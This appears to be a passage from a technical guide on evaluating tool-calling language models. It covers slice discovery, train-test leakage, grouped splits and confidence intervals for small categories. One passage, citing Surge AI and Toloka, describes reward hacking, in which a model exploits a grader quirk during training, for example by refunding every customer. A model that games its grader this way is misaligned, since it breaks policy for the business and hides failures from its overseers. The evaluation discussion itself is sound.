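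In **algorithmic measurement**, software does the first search for categories. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the images by how the system represented them internally, then compared groups with high and low error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so the method largely reproduced the radiologist's finding. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the known subgroups.

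Tool-calling tests can also contain shortcuts like the chest drain. If every decline case is a neat, machine-written sentence, a model might do well on the test by recognising the style, then fail on a customer's hurried message. A separate category for hastily typed requests would reveal this, but someone would first have to think of creating it.

### Automatic slice discovery

Researchers call a group of examples with a shared property a slice, and have built software to search for slices on which a model does badly. One such system, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), works in three stages. It first converts each image into a list of numbers, using a model that places images and text with similar meanings close together. It then groups images that are similar in content and in the kind of mistake the tested model makes. Finally, it describes each group with a phrase that lies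 close to it.

To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 tests in which they already knew the weak slice. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had unreliable labels, and others lacked a feature that the model had learned to rely on, like the chest drain. Domino found the slice in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It produced the slice's exact name in 35%.

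Those tests show whether software can recover a known weakness, but in practice a person has to look at a slice and decide what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to do this for a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of images and wrote down where they thought the model was weak. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than for that type of object in general.

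| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another discovery method | 49% |
| Random selection of the model's errors | 35% |

Domino does better here than in its own evaluation partly because any real weakness counted, not only those known in advance. Only its advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Slices that seemed to make sense were no more reliable than the rest. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two methods overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the software looks for groups with many errors, so it may pick out a dozen photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right.

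Discovery can still find weaknesses that the obvious categories miss. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a version of Domino to divide chest X-rays into 15 groups, forming the groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Dividing the images by recorded details such as age and sex did not reveal such weak groups. However, the discovered groups didn't correspond closely to those details, so it is hard to say what the patients in a weak group have in common.

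*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each test question requires. It then groups similar skills and splits each group into smaller ones, forming a tree that runs from broad abilities down to single questions. It flags a branch if the tested model's accuracy there is significantly below a chosen threshold and all the sizeable sub-branches are also weak, so it does not report "algebra" when the model struggles only with abstract algebra. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements, and 49.1% on geometry problems that involve trigonometry.

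Zeng and colleagues also checked their results on separate questions, where accuracy on the flagged skills was generally below the threshold. Training a model on new examples aimed at its flagged weaknesses raised its accuracy 2.5 times as much as training it on examples aimed at mathematics in general. But a flagged weakness isn't always a flaw in the model. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a branch that contained many toxic requests, because voters tended to prefer models that complied with them.

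Other systems sort the failures themselves. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to divide errors into a limited number of categories that must not overlap. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that collected 1,244 failures by AI agents and condensed them into 536 descriptions. These descriptions were less comprehensive than eight fixed categories, such as incomplete work, but distinguished more specific causes.

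A test category must be something a person can check without knowing what the model did, so a team has to rewrite a description of a failure before using it as a category. Suppose a team finds 40 conversations in which the model made up a delivery date. The team can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many customers left out the date, which might be 50 or 5,000. The category should therefore be "the customer did not give a required date" rather than "the model made up a date".

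### Confirmation on fresh data

If a team finds a category by looking at errors, it must confirm the weakness on examples that played no part in the search. Otherwise, the category's high error rate may be due to chance. Suppose a model gets 20% of requests wrong regardless of type, and a team sorts its results into 40 categories of 20 examples. The chance of an error rate of 40% or more is about 3% for any given category, but about 73% for at least one of the 40. If the team then writes 20 new examples for a category that showed such a rate, the expected error rate on them is still 20%.

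Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS to guard against this. An auditor lists yes/no properties of the test examples before looking at the errors, then divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout. In the discovery set, the software compares error rates with and without each property. It also randomly shuffles the yes/no labels many times to estimate how large a gap can arise by chance. Any property with a sufficiently large gap goes on to the holdout, where the gap must be in the same direction and at least ten percentage points.

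They tried it on 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code by looking things up across several tables. The error rate was 65% on questions with a long chain of look-ups and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, most of them closely related to it. The three largest gaps in the discovery set were 67, 55 and 44 points, and shrank to 48, 42 and 34 in the holdout. Shrinkage like this is expected, because gaps picked for being the largest tend to be partly due to chance.

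The holdout reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no pattern could be real, then ran the procedure 50,000 times for each of three sets of questions. For the set with the most candidate properties, at least one false pattern passed the discovery stage in 23% of runs and both stages in 8.5%. With a standard statistical correction for testing many candidates, those rates were 4.6% and 1.4%. For this set, the correction without a holdout raised fewer false alarms than JANUS with one (4.6% versus 8.5%), so the method of choosing candidates matters as well as the holdout.

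Real weaknesses can also fail the check. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a true 15-percentage-point gap less than 10% of the time. It confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, but Repantis and colleagues note that moderate differences may still exist there. A team that suspects a serious weakness but can't confirm it should collect more examples before ruling it out.

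Once a team has found a category by reading the errors in its held-out set, it can't use the same examples to confirm that category. Homeyer and colleagues go further and say that a test set should be used only once, on a finished system. For the shop, the simplest solution is to write new requests that fit the category's description, preferably with help from someone who hasn't seen the failures. That person is less likely to copy the details that caused the original failures.

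### Are the categories arbitrary?

Another team could have divided the same requests differently, so the choice of categories needs justifying. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) merges more than sixty categories of error, collected from 27 papers on AI agents, into six groups. Several independent classifications closely match these groups, which the paper treats as evidence that the groups are valid. This is some reassurance, but the papers may rest on the same assumptions, and anyone merging more than sixty categories into six has a lot of freedom to make the groups match other classifications.

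*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) takes the opposite view, that there is no true set of categories to discover. It groups failures by what would fix them: repairing the surrounding software, changing an agent's role, or adding knowledge about the task. This seems the better way to justify the categories in tool-calling tests. A missing order number and a forbidden refund belong in separate categories because the developer would fix them differently, whether or not the division reflects anything deep about the model.

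A category result also holds even if the test could have been divided differently. If a shop's policy forbids refunds for 100 of the test requests and the model issues refunds for 40 of them, it made those 40 errors however the requests are grouped. But the choice of categories does affect any score calculated across them, such as a macro-average or a worst-category score. A developer who chooses the categories after seeing the results can hide a weakness, which is a good reason to fix them beforehand.

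The boundaries still have to be clear enough for other people to apply. When Johnson and colleagues showed three students the same slice, at least one described it differently from the others 75% of the time. A team can test its own definitions by having two people label the same requests separately and checking where they disagree. If it also publishes the labels for each request, anyone who prefers other categories can regroup the results without rerunning the model.

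## How should the held-out data be separated from the training data?

If a team shuffles its categorized requests and holds out a fifth, the model can look better than it is. Many tool-calling requests are very similar to each other, so similar ones can end up in both the training and held-out data.

### Why a random split can mislead

Suppose the shop's team writes refund requests from 20 templates, such as "I'd like a refund for order [number]", and fills in each one with ten different order numbers. A random split puts about 40 of the 200 requests in the test set. Each test request almost certainly shares a template with a training request, because the chance that the other nine from its template are all in the test set too is less than one in a million. A model that has memorised the right response to each template will therefore pass. The test shows that the model can handle a new order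 number, but gives little evidence of how it would handle a request that is worded differently.

A stratified split doesn't solve this problem, because it still picks the examples within each category at random.

Requests that share a tool cause a similar problem. A model trained on hundreds of refund requests may memorize that the refund tool requires an order number. It can then ask for a missing number without using the tool's description, and may fail on a tool that wasn't in its training data.

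Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) report an extreme case in *STUN-Bench*. They compared ways of choosing the right tool for a request from a catalogue of 3,180. A simple classifier, trained on 25,000 requests labelled with the right tool, chose correctly for 81.7% of 729 test requests, 23 percentage points more than the best method that used a language model. The classifier only matches words and never sees the tools' descriptions. Chakraborty and colleagues had deleted copies and near copies of the test requests from the training data, but the data still held other requests for nearly every test tool, with much the same vocabulary.

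Any team can check its own split by running a word-matching program on the test set. If the program scores well, a model could also score well by learning which words go with which tool.

### What each kind of split can show

In a grouped split, the team sorts related examples into groups and puts each group entirely in either the training data or the held-out data. How the team defines a group determines what the result can show.

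| What the team keeps together | What is new in the test | Claim a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random or stratified split) | Details such as order numbers | The model handles familiar requests with new values |
| Template | The phrasing of the request | It handles new wording |
| Tool | The tool and its description | It can use, or leave alone, a tool it has only read about |
| Domain | The subject and all its tools | It handles a new kind of task |
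| Environment | A whole business, with its own records and rules | It can work in a new setting |

How broad the groups should be depends on whether the model will need to use new tools. If the shop will only ever use its two tools, it should group by template, because a test on new tools would measure an ability the shop doesn't need. A company that sells an assistant to other businesses, each with its own tools, should hold out tools or whole environments. The AWS test described earlier did use new tools, though it reported only averages.

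New tools also differ in how closely they resemble the training tools. A forecast tool, for example, is a weak test for a model trained on a weather tool. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) sorts tools into three groups by similarity. On 330 requests that each required tools from all three groups, a model trained only on examples of correct tool use favoured the high-similarity group, which the paper calls "an unnecessary tool-calling bias". A test whose new tools all resemble the training tools could easily fail to reveal this bias.

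### An algorithm for a grouped and stratified split

A team can keep groups whole and still control the number of examples in each category. It takes five steps.

1. Label each example with its category, its template and every tool it offers, including tools the model should not call. If the team made one request from another by deleting a value, the two belong to the same group.
2. Delete near-duplicates, including those that sit in different groups.
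3. Set a target number of test examples for each category, then choose the whole groups that come closest to those targets.
4. If a category is still short, write new examples for the held-out groups. Moving examples over from the training side would undo the split.
5. Freeze the split before training starts, by recording which examples belong to which side and restricting access to the test set.

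Step 2 can't replace the grouping. Chakraborty and colleagues scored the similarity of pairs of requests, with 1 as the maximum, and deleted 1,916 training requests that were exact copies of a test request or scored at least 0.95 against one. After that, 319 of the 729 test requests still had a paraphrase in the training data that scored 0.90 or more. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 deleted 11,800 requests, but the word-matching classifier still got 77.4% right.

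Step 1 is harder when examples offer several tools, because one request can link two groups that would otherwise be separate. The team can put both tools on the same side of the split, drop the request, or replace one of the tools if it was included only as a distraction.

Here is the method on an invented set of 262 requests for five tools, after the team has deleted 12 near-duplicates:

| Tool | Call | Ask | Decline | Total |
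|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 50 | 5 | 15 | 70 |
| Flights | 30 | 25 | 5 | 60 |
| Currency | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Calendar | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| Refunds | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| **All tools** | **150** | **60** | **40** | **250** |

The team wants to hold out two of the five tools, so it aims for 40% of each category: 60 call cases, 24 ask cases and 16 decline cases. It measures how far each pair of tools is from this target with the formula

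gap = |calls − 60| / 60 + |asks − 24| / 24 + |declines − 16| / 16

Dividing by the target gives the rare categories enough influence. Missing by six is a small error for call cases and a large one for decline cases. There are only ten pairs, so the team can check them all. These are the best two and the worst:

| Held-out tools | Call | Ask | Decline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency and calendar | 50 | 25 | 15 | 0.27 |
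| Flights and currency | 60 | 35 | 15 | 0.52 |
| Weather and currency | 80 | 15 | 25 | 1.27 |

The team holds out the currency and calendar tools. To get at least 25 examples of each action, it has to write ten more decline cases, such as "What was a dollar worth in yen in 1995?" for a converter that has only today's rates. The test set then has 100 requests and the training set has 160. A random stratified split could have met the original targets exactly, but would have put all five tools in both the training and test sets.

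With hundreds of tools, there are too many ways to split them to check every one. A program can start with the tools that have the most examples of the rarest category, and put each in the training or held-out set, whichever brings the counts closer to the target.

The team should also hold out some templates for the weather, flight and refund tools, as a second test. Suppose the model gets 90% of the decline cases right for these tools and 50% for the new ones. Its accuracy on decline cases seems to depend on whether it was trained on the tool, which neither test could have shown alone.

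The main weakness of this design is that two tools are a small sample of all the tools a customer might add. Writing another hundred currency requests wouldn't fix this. The team could train five models, each with a different tool left out, and average the results, but would have to pay for five training runs.

### ToolLLM's three levels and what became of them

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of this kind in *ToolLLM*. They collected 3,451 tools in 49 categories from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, had ChatGPT write instructions for them, and trained an open model, ToolLLaMA, on solutions to those instructions. They tested it at three levels: new instructions for tools in the training data, new tools from a category in the training data, and new tools from a new category. Some instructions required one tool and others several. Not every level made sense for every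 kind of instruction, so there were six test groups.

These are the pass rates for the single-tool groups, with the same search procedure for each model:

| Test group | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions, known tools | 57.0% | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| New tools, known category | 61.0% | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| New tools, new category | 62.0% | 60.5% | 67.0% |

ToolLLaMA did slightly better on new tools than on known ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Qin and colleagues didn't train on these tools, also scored higher on the new-tool groups. This suggests that those groups were easier. Comparing against such models helps to separate how hard a group is from how unfamiliar it is. Compared with ChatGPT, ToolLLaMA was 2.5 points ahead on known tools, 4 points behind on new tools in a known category, and 1.5 points ahead on new tools in a new category, so there is no sign of a large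 drop. But each instruction came with the right tools already selected, and none of the six groups was set aside for no-call cases.

Researchers have kept using these groups. *StableToolBench* (2024) cut the original 1,100 instructions to 765 that its judges considered solvable. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) evaluates on the same 765, and *ToolOmni* (2026) calls the collection an ideal testbed for generalization.

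Chakraborty and colleagues checked whether the "unseen" tools were absent from the training data. The collection's public pool of about 200,000 instructions contains every test request word for word. It also contains other labelled requests for all 172 supposedly new tools in the two single-tool groups. Training on the whole pool therefore includes training on the test requests, and removing only those requests still leaves training examples for the supposedly new tools.

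They measured the effect on a retriever, a program that searches the catalogue and passes a few candidate tools to the language model. They retrained ToolLLM's retriever on three sets of data and counted how often the right tools were among its top five candidates.

| Training data | New tools, known category | New tools, new category | Known tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 69.6% | 77.7% | 72.1% |
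| Without the held-out tools | 33.0% | 30.7% | 73.9% |
| Random sample of about the same reduced size | 70.5% | 82.7% | not reported here |

Removing the held-out tools from the training data cut the score on those tools by more than half and made no difference for known tools. Removing a similar amount of data at random did not cause a comparable drop, so the loss came from the missing tools and not from the smaller training set. The effect varies a lot, though: with a different retriever and carefully matched training data, exposure to the held-out tools raised the score by only 5.6 points.

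The leak can also reverse a comparison, so that a method that makes new tools harder to find looks like an improvement. Chakraborty and colleagues tested a method in which organisations pool their past requests to help a retriever find tools. When the pool covered the test tools, the method raised the share of requests sent to the right tool from 52.8% to 58.7%. When the pool left out the 172 tools, it fell to 42.2%, because stored requests for familiar tools crowded out the descriptions of new ones.

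None of this overturns ToolLLaMA's own results, since Qin and colleagues gave that model the right tools and the audit concerns retrievers. A language model that can read a tool's description may also depend less on having seen the tool. In *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples that included none of the test tools. The model named the right tool for 89.8% of single-call requests, compared with 89.9% and 90.0% in two runs trained on randomly drawn data of the same size. This is good evidence that the ability to call tools carries over to new ones. However, the test, which was assembled from public benchmarks, left out irrelevance cases, so it doesn't show whether a model also refrains from calling new tools when none of them fits the request.

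### Holding out a whole environment

*Teaching a 4B agent enterprise tool use*, by Toloka, a company that sells training data, describes a test with a broader separation. The account is Toloka's own, and the company calls its numbers early. Toloka built about 1,900 customer-service tasks in eleven simulated businesses, including a bank's HR office and a telecom operator. It held out 374 tasks for evaluation and kept one business, an airline cargo desk, out of training entirely. A task counts as solved only if the right records changed and the customer received the right information.

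Before Toloka trained it, Qwen3.5-4B solved 6.2% of the tasks overall and none in four of the eleven businesses. Toloka first trained the model to imitate successful attempts by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning.

| Environment | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Airline cargo (never in training) | 11.2% | 43.5% |
| Pharmaceutical company | 25.9% | 58.2% |
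| Telecom operator | 66.7% | 84.7% |
| Average of all eleven | 49.0% | 70.5% |

These averages imply that the ten businesses used in training averaged 52.8% after imitation and 73.2% after reinforcement learning. The cargo desk therefore trailed them by 42 points after imitation and 30 after reinforcement learning. Some of that gap may be because cargo tasks are harder, and Toloka doesn't give the untrained model's score on them. One unseen business is also weak evidence of how the model would do on another. Even so, the overall figure of 70.8% would badly mislead a buyer whose business wasn't among the ten.

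Surge AI, which also sells training environments, argues that held-out tasks from a model's training environments can't reveal one important kind of failure. During reinforcement learning, a model can exploit any consistent feature of an environment, such as a quirk in the grader. The held-out tasks have the same quirk, so the model keeps scoring well on them. Suppose the grader checks that a refund went through but not whether the shop's policy allowed it. A model that refunds everyone would do well in training and on the held-out tasks, and would fail only in a test whose grader also checks the policy.

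Surge AI therefore also tested its trained model, a version of Qwen3.5-122B, on outside benchmarks that it didn't use to tune the training or choose which version to keep. The model gained 17.3 points on held-out tasks from the training environments, 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL V4. The smaller gains on the outside benchmarks fit the argument but don't prove that the model exploited anything, because the benchmarks also test different skills and leave different amounts of room to improve.

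The argument applies to Toloka's cargo desk too. The same company built all eleven businesses, so they may share conventions that a twelfth business would not. Toloka did check for exploitation. A separate judge reviewed the attempts and found that about 1% passed the automatic check while breaking the judge's criteria. Toloka also ran two outside benchmarks. On one of them, τ³-bench, the overall score rose from 56.6 to 59.4, but the telecom score fell. Toloka says its training had taught the model to try to use tools that belonged to the customer, a failure that appeared only on the outside benchmark.

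### How a holdout wears out

Even a well-separated test set becomes less informative with use. One cause is using it to choose between versions of a model, as the developer described earlier did when keeping the best of 20 prompts. Suppose all 20 are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80% in some category. If the category has 50 test examples, the best of the 20 scores will be about 90% on average, just by luck. With 1,000 examples, it will be about 82%. This assumes that the versions make unrelated mistakes. Real versions tend to fail on the same requests, which reduces the effect, but scores for small categories still become unreliable much faster than the overall score.

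Public release can also put test requests into training data without the developer noticing. ToolRet-train, a public collection of 208,826 training examples assembled from several sources, contains 532 of the 729 test requests that Chakraborty and colleagues checked. A developer could train on it without opening the original test. Of sixteen published methods that learn from the same pool of instructions, only two are reported to have excluded the test requests, and only two to have excluded the held-out tools. Exclusions may have gone unreported for some of the others.

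A held-out test also becomes less informative when developers train on the requests the model failed. Suppose a model fails 12 held-out refund requests, and the developers add them to the training set with correct answers. The model will probably pass them next time, but the team won't know whether it learned the refund policy or those 12 answers. Training on close paraphrases causes the same problem. It is safer to write new training examples from a description of the failure and to remove the 12 originals from the test.

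### Sealed sets and regenerated variants

The simplest protection is a second test set that the developers never see. Someone outside the team runs it only on release candidates and reports the score for each category without showing the examples. The everyday test set can then become less reliable with repeated use without affecting the final decision. However, each run reveals something about the second set, so if the developers repeatedly adjust a failed candidate and retest it, they are selecting on that set as well. The second set also takes about as much work to write as the first. If the same people wrote both in the same way, the two will share the quirks that Surge AI warns about.

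The alternative is to generate fresh variants of the test before each round. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simple location and calculation tasks until it was nearly perfect on the ordinary test, then changed the test in ways that never appeared in training. Compared with the ordinary test, the model trained by imitation scored 50 points lower when a tool kept its familiar name but had a new description that forbade using it, and 28 points lower when two tools had to run in the reverse order.

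Lv and colleagues then trained the model on deliberately disrupted examples, including some in which a necessary tool failed and no other could replace it. The rate at which the model correctly gave up in such cases rose from almost zero to more than 97%. They generated the disruptions without reference to the specific variations in the test, so this is better evidence than a repeat of the old failures would be. But the training and the test covered the same kind of breakdown, so the result doesn't show that the model would decline when a request leaves out a necessary fact.

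Variants also have limits. If only the names and numbers in a template change, a model that has memorised the template can still pass. A small change can also alter the correct answer. Under the shop's 30-day limit, changing "bought ten days ago" to "bought forty days ago" turns a call case into a decline case, and someone has to update the label. One round of variants may be harder than the last, so a team comparing a new model with an old one has to run both on the new variants.

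## How many examples does each category need, and when should a gap block a release?

A well-separated test can still be too small to reveal much about one category. For example, the AWS test of 300 examples would have had only 45 decline cases if its mix matched the training data. Suppose a model gets 40 of the 45 right, or 89%. The same model might get 36 or 43 right on a different 45 requests, so the team has to work out how far its true accuracy could be from 89%.

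True accuracy here means accuracy on all requests of the same kind, not just the 45 in the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), and uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the test questions alone. It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A release decision depends on generalized accuracy, because customers will send new requests.

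### What a small category can show

If *a* is the observed accuracy on *n* examples, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true accuracy:

(*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson score interval is a 95% interval, so it would contain the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests. If the model gets 40 of 45 decline cases right, the interval runs from 76.5% to 95.2%. The rate at which it wrongly makes a call in such cases might therefore be anywhere from about one in twenty to nearly one in four.

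The more familiar formula, *a* ± 1.96√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), gives 79.7% to 98.1%. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulated 100-question tests, where the true accuracy was known, the "95%" interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

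Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For 40 correct out of 45, the Bayesian interval is also roughly 76% to 95%. The disagreement with Miller matters for the category scores but hardly affects the overall score, where the limits of the two formulas differ by half a percentage point at 270 correct out of 300.

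The familiar confidence interval formula does worst when a model makes no mistakes, because the interval then shrinks to exactly 100%. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent examples is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives an upper limit of approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. A perfect score on 45 decline cases is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 6% to 7%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require about 300 examples with no failures.

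| Examples in the category | 95% interval if the model scores 90% | Failure rate still possible after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 15% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 6% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% |

Halving the width of a category's confidence interval takes about four times as many examples. Fifty examples are enough to tell whether a model scores 90% or 60% in a category, but ruling out a rare and serious mistake takes several hundred.

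### Dividing a fixed number of examples

Few teams can write 400 examples for every category, so they have to decide which categories get more. The answer depends on whether they care most about the overall score or about the categories. With the weights and accuracies from earlier, *w*ₖ and *a*ₖ, and *n*ₖ examples in category *k*, the variance of the overall score is

Var(*A*) = *w*₁²*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)/*n*₁ + *w*₂²*a*₂(1 − *a*₂)/*n*₂ + …

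The square root of this variance is the standard error, and the overall score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval. Because the formula squares the weights, a category with 15% of the weight adds very little to the uncertainty of the overall score, even if the team has barely tested it.

Proportional allocation gives each category a share of the examples equal to its share of the weight. Equal allocation gives every category the same number. Neyman allocation makes the overall score as precise as possible by setting *n*ₖ in proportion to *w*ₖ√(*a*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)), which favours categories with a large weight or an accuracy near 50%. The team has to guess these accuracies before the test.

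Suppose the team has 300 examples to divide among three categories, and the weights are 60% for call cases, 25% for ask cases and 15% for decline cases. From experience with an earlier model, the team expects accuracies of 80%, 80% and 98%, respectively.

| Allocation | Call | Ask | Decline | Uncertainty of the overall score | Decline failure rate still possible after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
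| Proportional | 180 | 75 | 45 | ±4.2 points | 6% |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | ±5.1 points | 3% |
| Neyman | 199 | 83 | 18 | ±4.1 points | 15% |

Neyman allocation improves the precision of the overall score by a tenth of a point but removes more than half of the decline cases. It removes them because the team expects the model to decline correctly. If a new training run has broken that behaviour, the allocation has taken examples away from the category where the team needs them most.

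Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, found this problem with image classifiers. To estimate a model's overall accuracy from a small number of labelled images, they grouped the images by how likely the model was to be right. Proportional sampling from these groups was as precise as a random sample up to ten times larger, though on some datasets it was no more precise than a random sample of the same size. Neyman allocation was sometimes better still, but sometimes worse than a plain random sample because it relied on poor estimates of how much the results varied within each group. On one dataset, it took too few images from the group where the model seemed almost certain to be right, although the results there varied considerably. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as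 the default. This works well for estimating overall accuracy, but it still leaves a rare category with few examples.

It is better to set a minimum number of examples for each important category and correct the overall score afterwards. Suppose the team keeps the 180 call cases and 75 ask cases but raises the number of decline cases to 150. The model gets 90% of the call cases right, 80% of the ask cases and 50% of the decline cases. Counting all 405 examples equally gives 73.3%, which is too low because the test now has a far larger share of decline cases than real use does. Weighting the three accuracies by their shares of real use (60%, 25% and 15%) gives the correct score of 81.5%. Each decline example then counts for 0.3 of a call example.

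Extra examples of a rare category can be hard to find. If one customer message in a hundred calls for a refusal, the team would have to read about 30,000 messages to collect 300. The team can write the examples instead, but the interval then applies to requests like the ones it wrote and may not hold for the ones customers send.

### Comparing two versions on the same examples

A developer deciding whether to release an update mostly wants to know whether it is worse than the current version. This takes more examples than measuring one version, because both results are uncertain. Miller gives a formula for the number required, which for one answer per question comes to

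*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the change the team wants to detect and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single example. The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change of size *δ* at 80%.

Suppose accuracy in a category falls from 90% to 80%. If the team tests each version on separate examples, *V* is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.25, so the team needs 196 examples per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With 45 per version, the chance is about 27%, and accuracy would have to fall to 67% for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

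Testing both versions on the same examples helps, because they tend to find the same requests easy or hard. Here are invented results for 100 decline cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 80 | 10 |
| **Old version wrong** | 2 | 8 |

The old version scored 90% and the new one 82%. The 88 examples that both passed or both failed don't help determine which is better. Of the other 12, the old version passed 10 and the new one passed 2. If the two were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the exact form of McNemar's test gives a 3.9% chance of a split at least this uneven. An analyst who had only the two totals, and treated them as results on separate examples, would get a probability of about 10% and might dismiss the fall as chance.

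In a paired test, *V* is the share of examples that only the new version gets wrong, plus the share that only the new version gets right, minus *δ*². The table assumes that the second share is 2%.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Separate examples, for each version | Shared examples |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 680 | 275 |
| 80% | 200 | 100 |
| 70% | 60 | 40 |

Pairing doesn't reduce the number of examples needed if the versions make unrelated mistakes. It also requires the team to keep the result for every example, so the team can't use it to compare a new model with a competitor that publishes only totals.

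### Paraphrases and repeated runs

All these calculations assume that the examples are independent. The shop's 200 refund requests aren't independent, because they were written from 20 templates with ten order numbers each. If a model misunderstands one template, it will probably fail all ten requests. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if requests from the same template are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With *m* requests per template, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which is called the design effect.

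Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how shared templates affect scores on a test of school mathematics problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval was about as narrow as with 100, but it contained the right score only 51% of the time.

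The correlation within templates was about 0.74. If the shop's requests behaved the same way, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, and the 200 requests would be equivalent to about 26 independent ones. But the correlation varies widely between kinds of group. For programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a typical value of 0.04, which would make the 200 requests equivalent to about 150. A team therefore has to estimate the correlation on its own data, which it can do using earlier models' results. On the programming benchmark, ten earlier systems were enough to predict how noisy a typical new system's score would be, usually to within 3%.

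Analysts can also correct for groups after the test. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group, and found them three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading benchmark. This correction is unreliable with too few groups. Qiu tried a similar one, which repeatedly resamples whole templates, on ten templates with ten problems each, and the 95% interval contained the true score only 85% of the time. The shop's team would learn more from writing 20 new templates than adding 200 order numbers.

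Repeating each example also adds less information than adding new ones. Models often respond differently to the same request, so repetition removes some noise. In Miller's worked example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, *K* runs per question multiply the variance by (1 + 2/*K*)/3. At that rate, running 45 decline cases five times each, or 225 runs in total, gives about the same precision as running 96 cases once. More repetitions could never raise that equivalent above 135 cases, because they would still cover only 45 requests.

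Repeated runs do show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time, which a single run can't. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. The two can have identical accuracy, but developers can target a fix only at the first kind of failure. If the shop's model wrongly refunds the same five requests in every run, the team can look for what those requests have in common. But a customer who keeps asking will eventually get a refund if the model wrongly grants any request one time in twenty.

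### False alarms across many categories

Chance findings are as much of a problem when a team compares two versions of a model as when it searches for weak categories. If an update changes nothing and the team tests 20 categories independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

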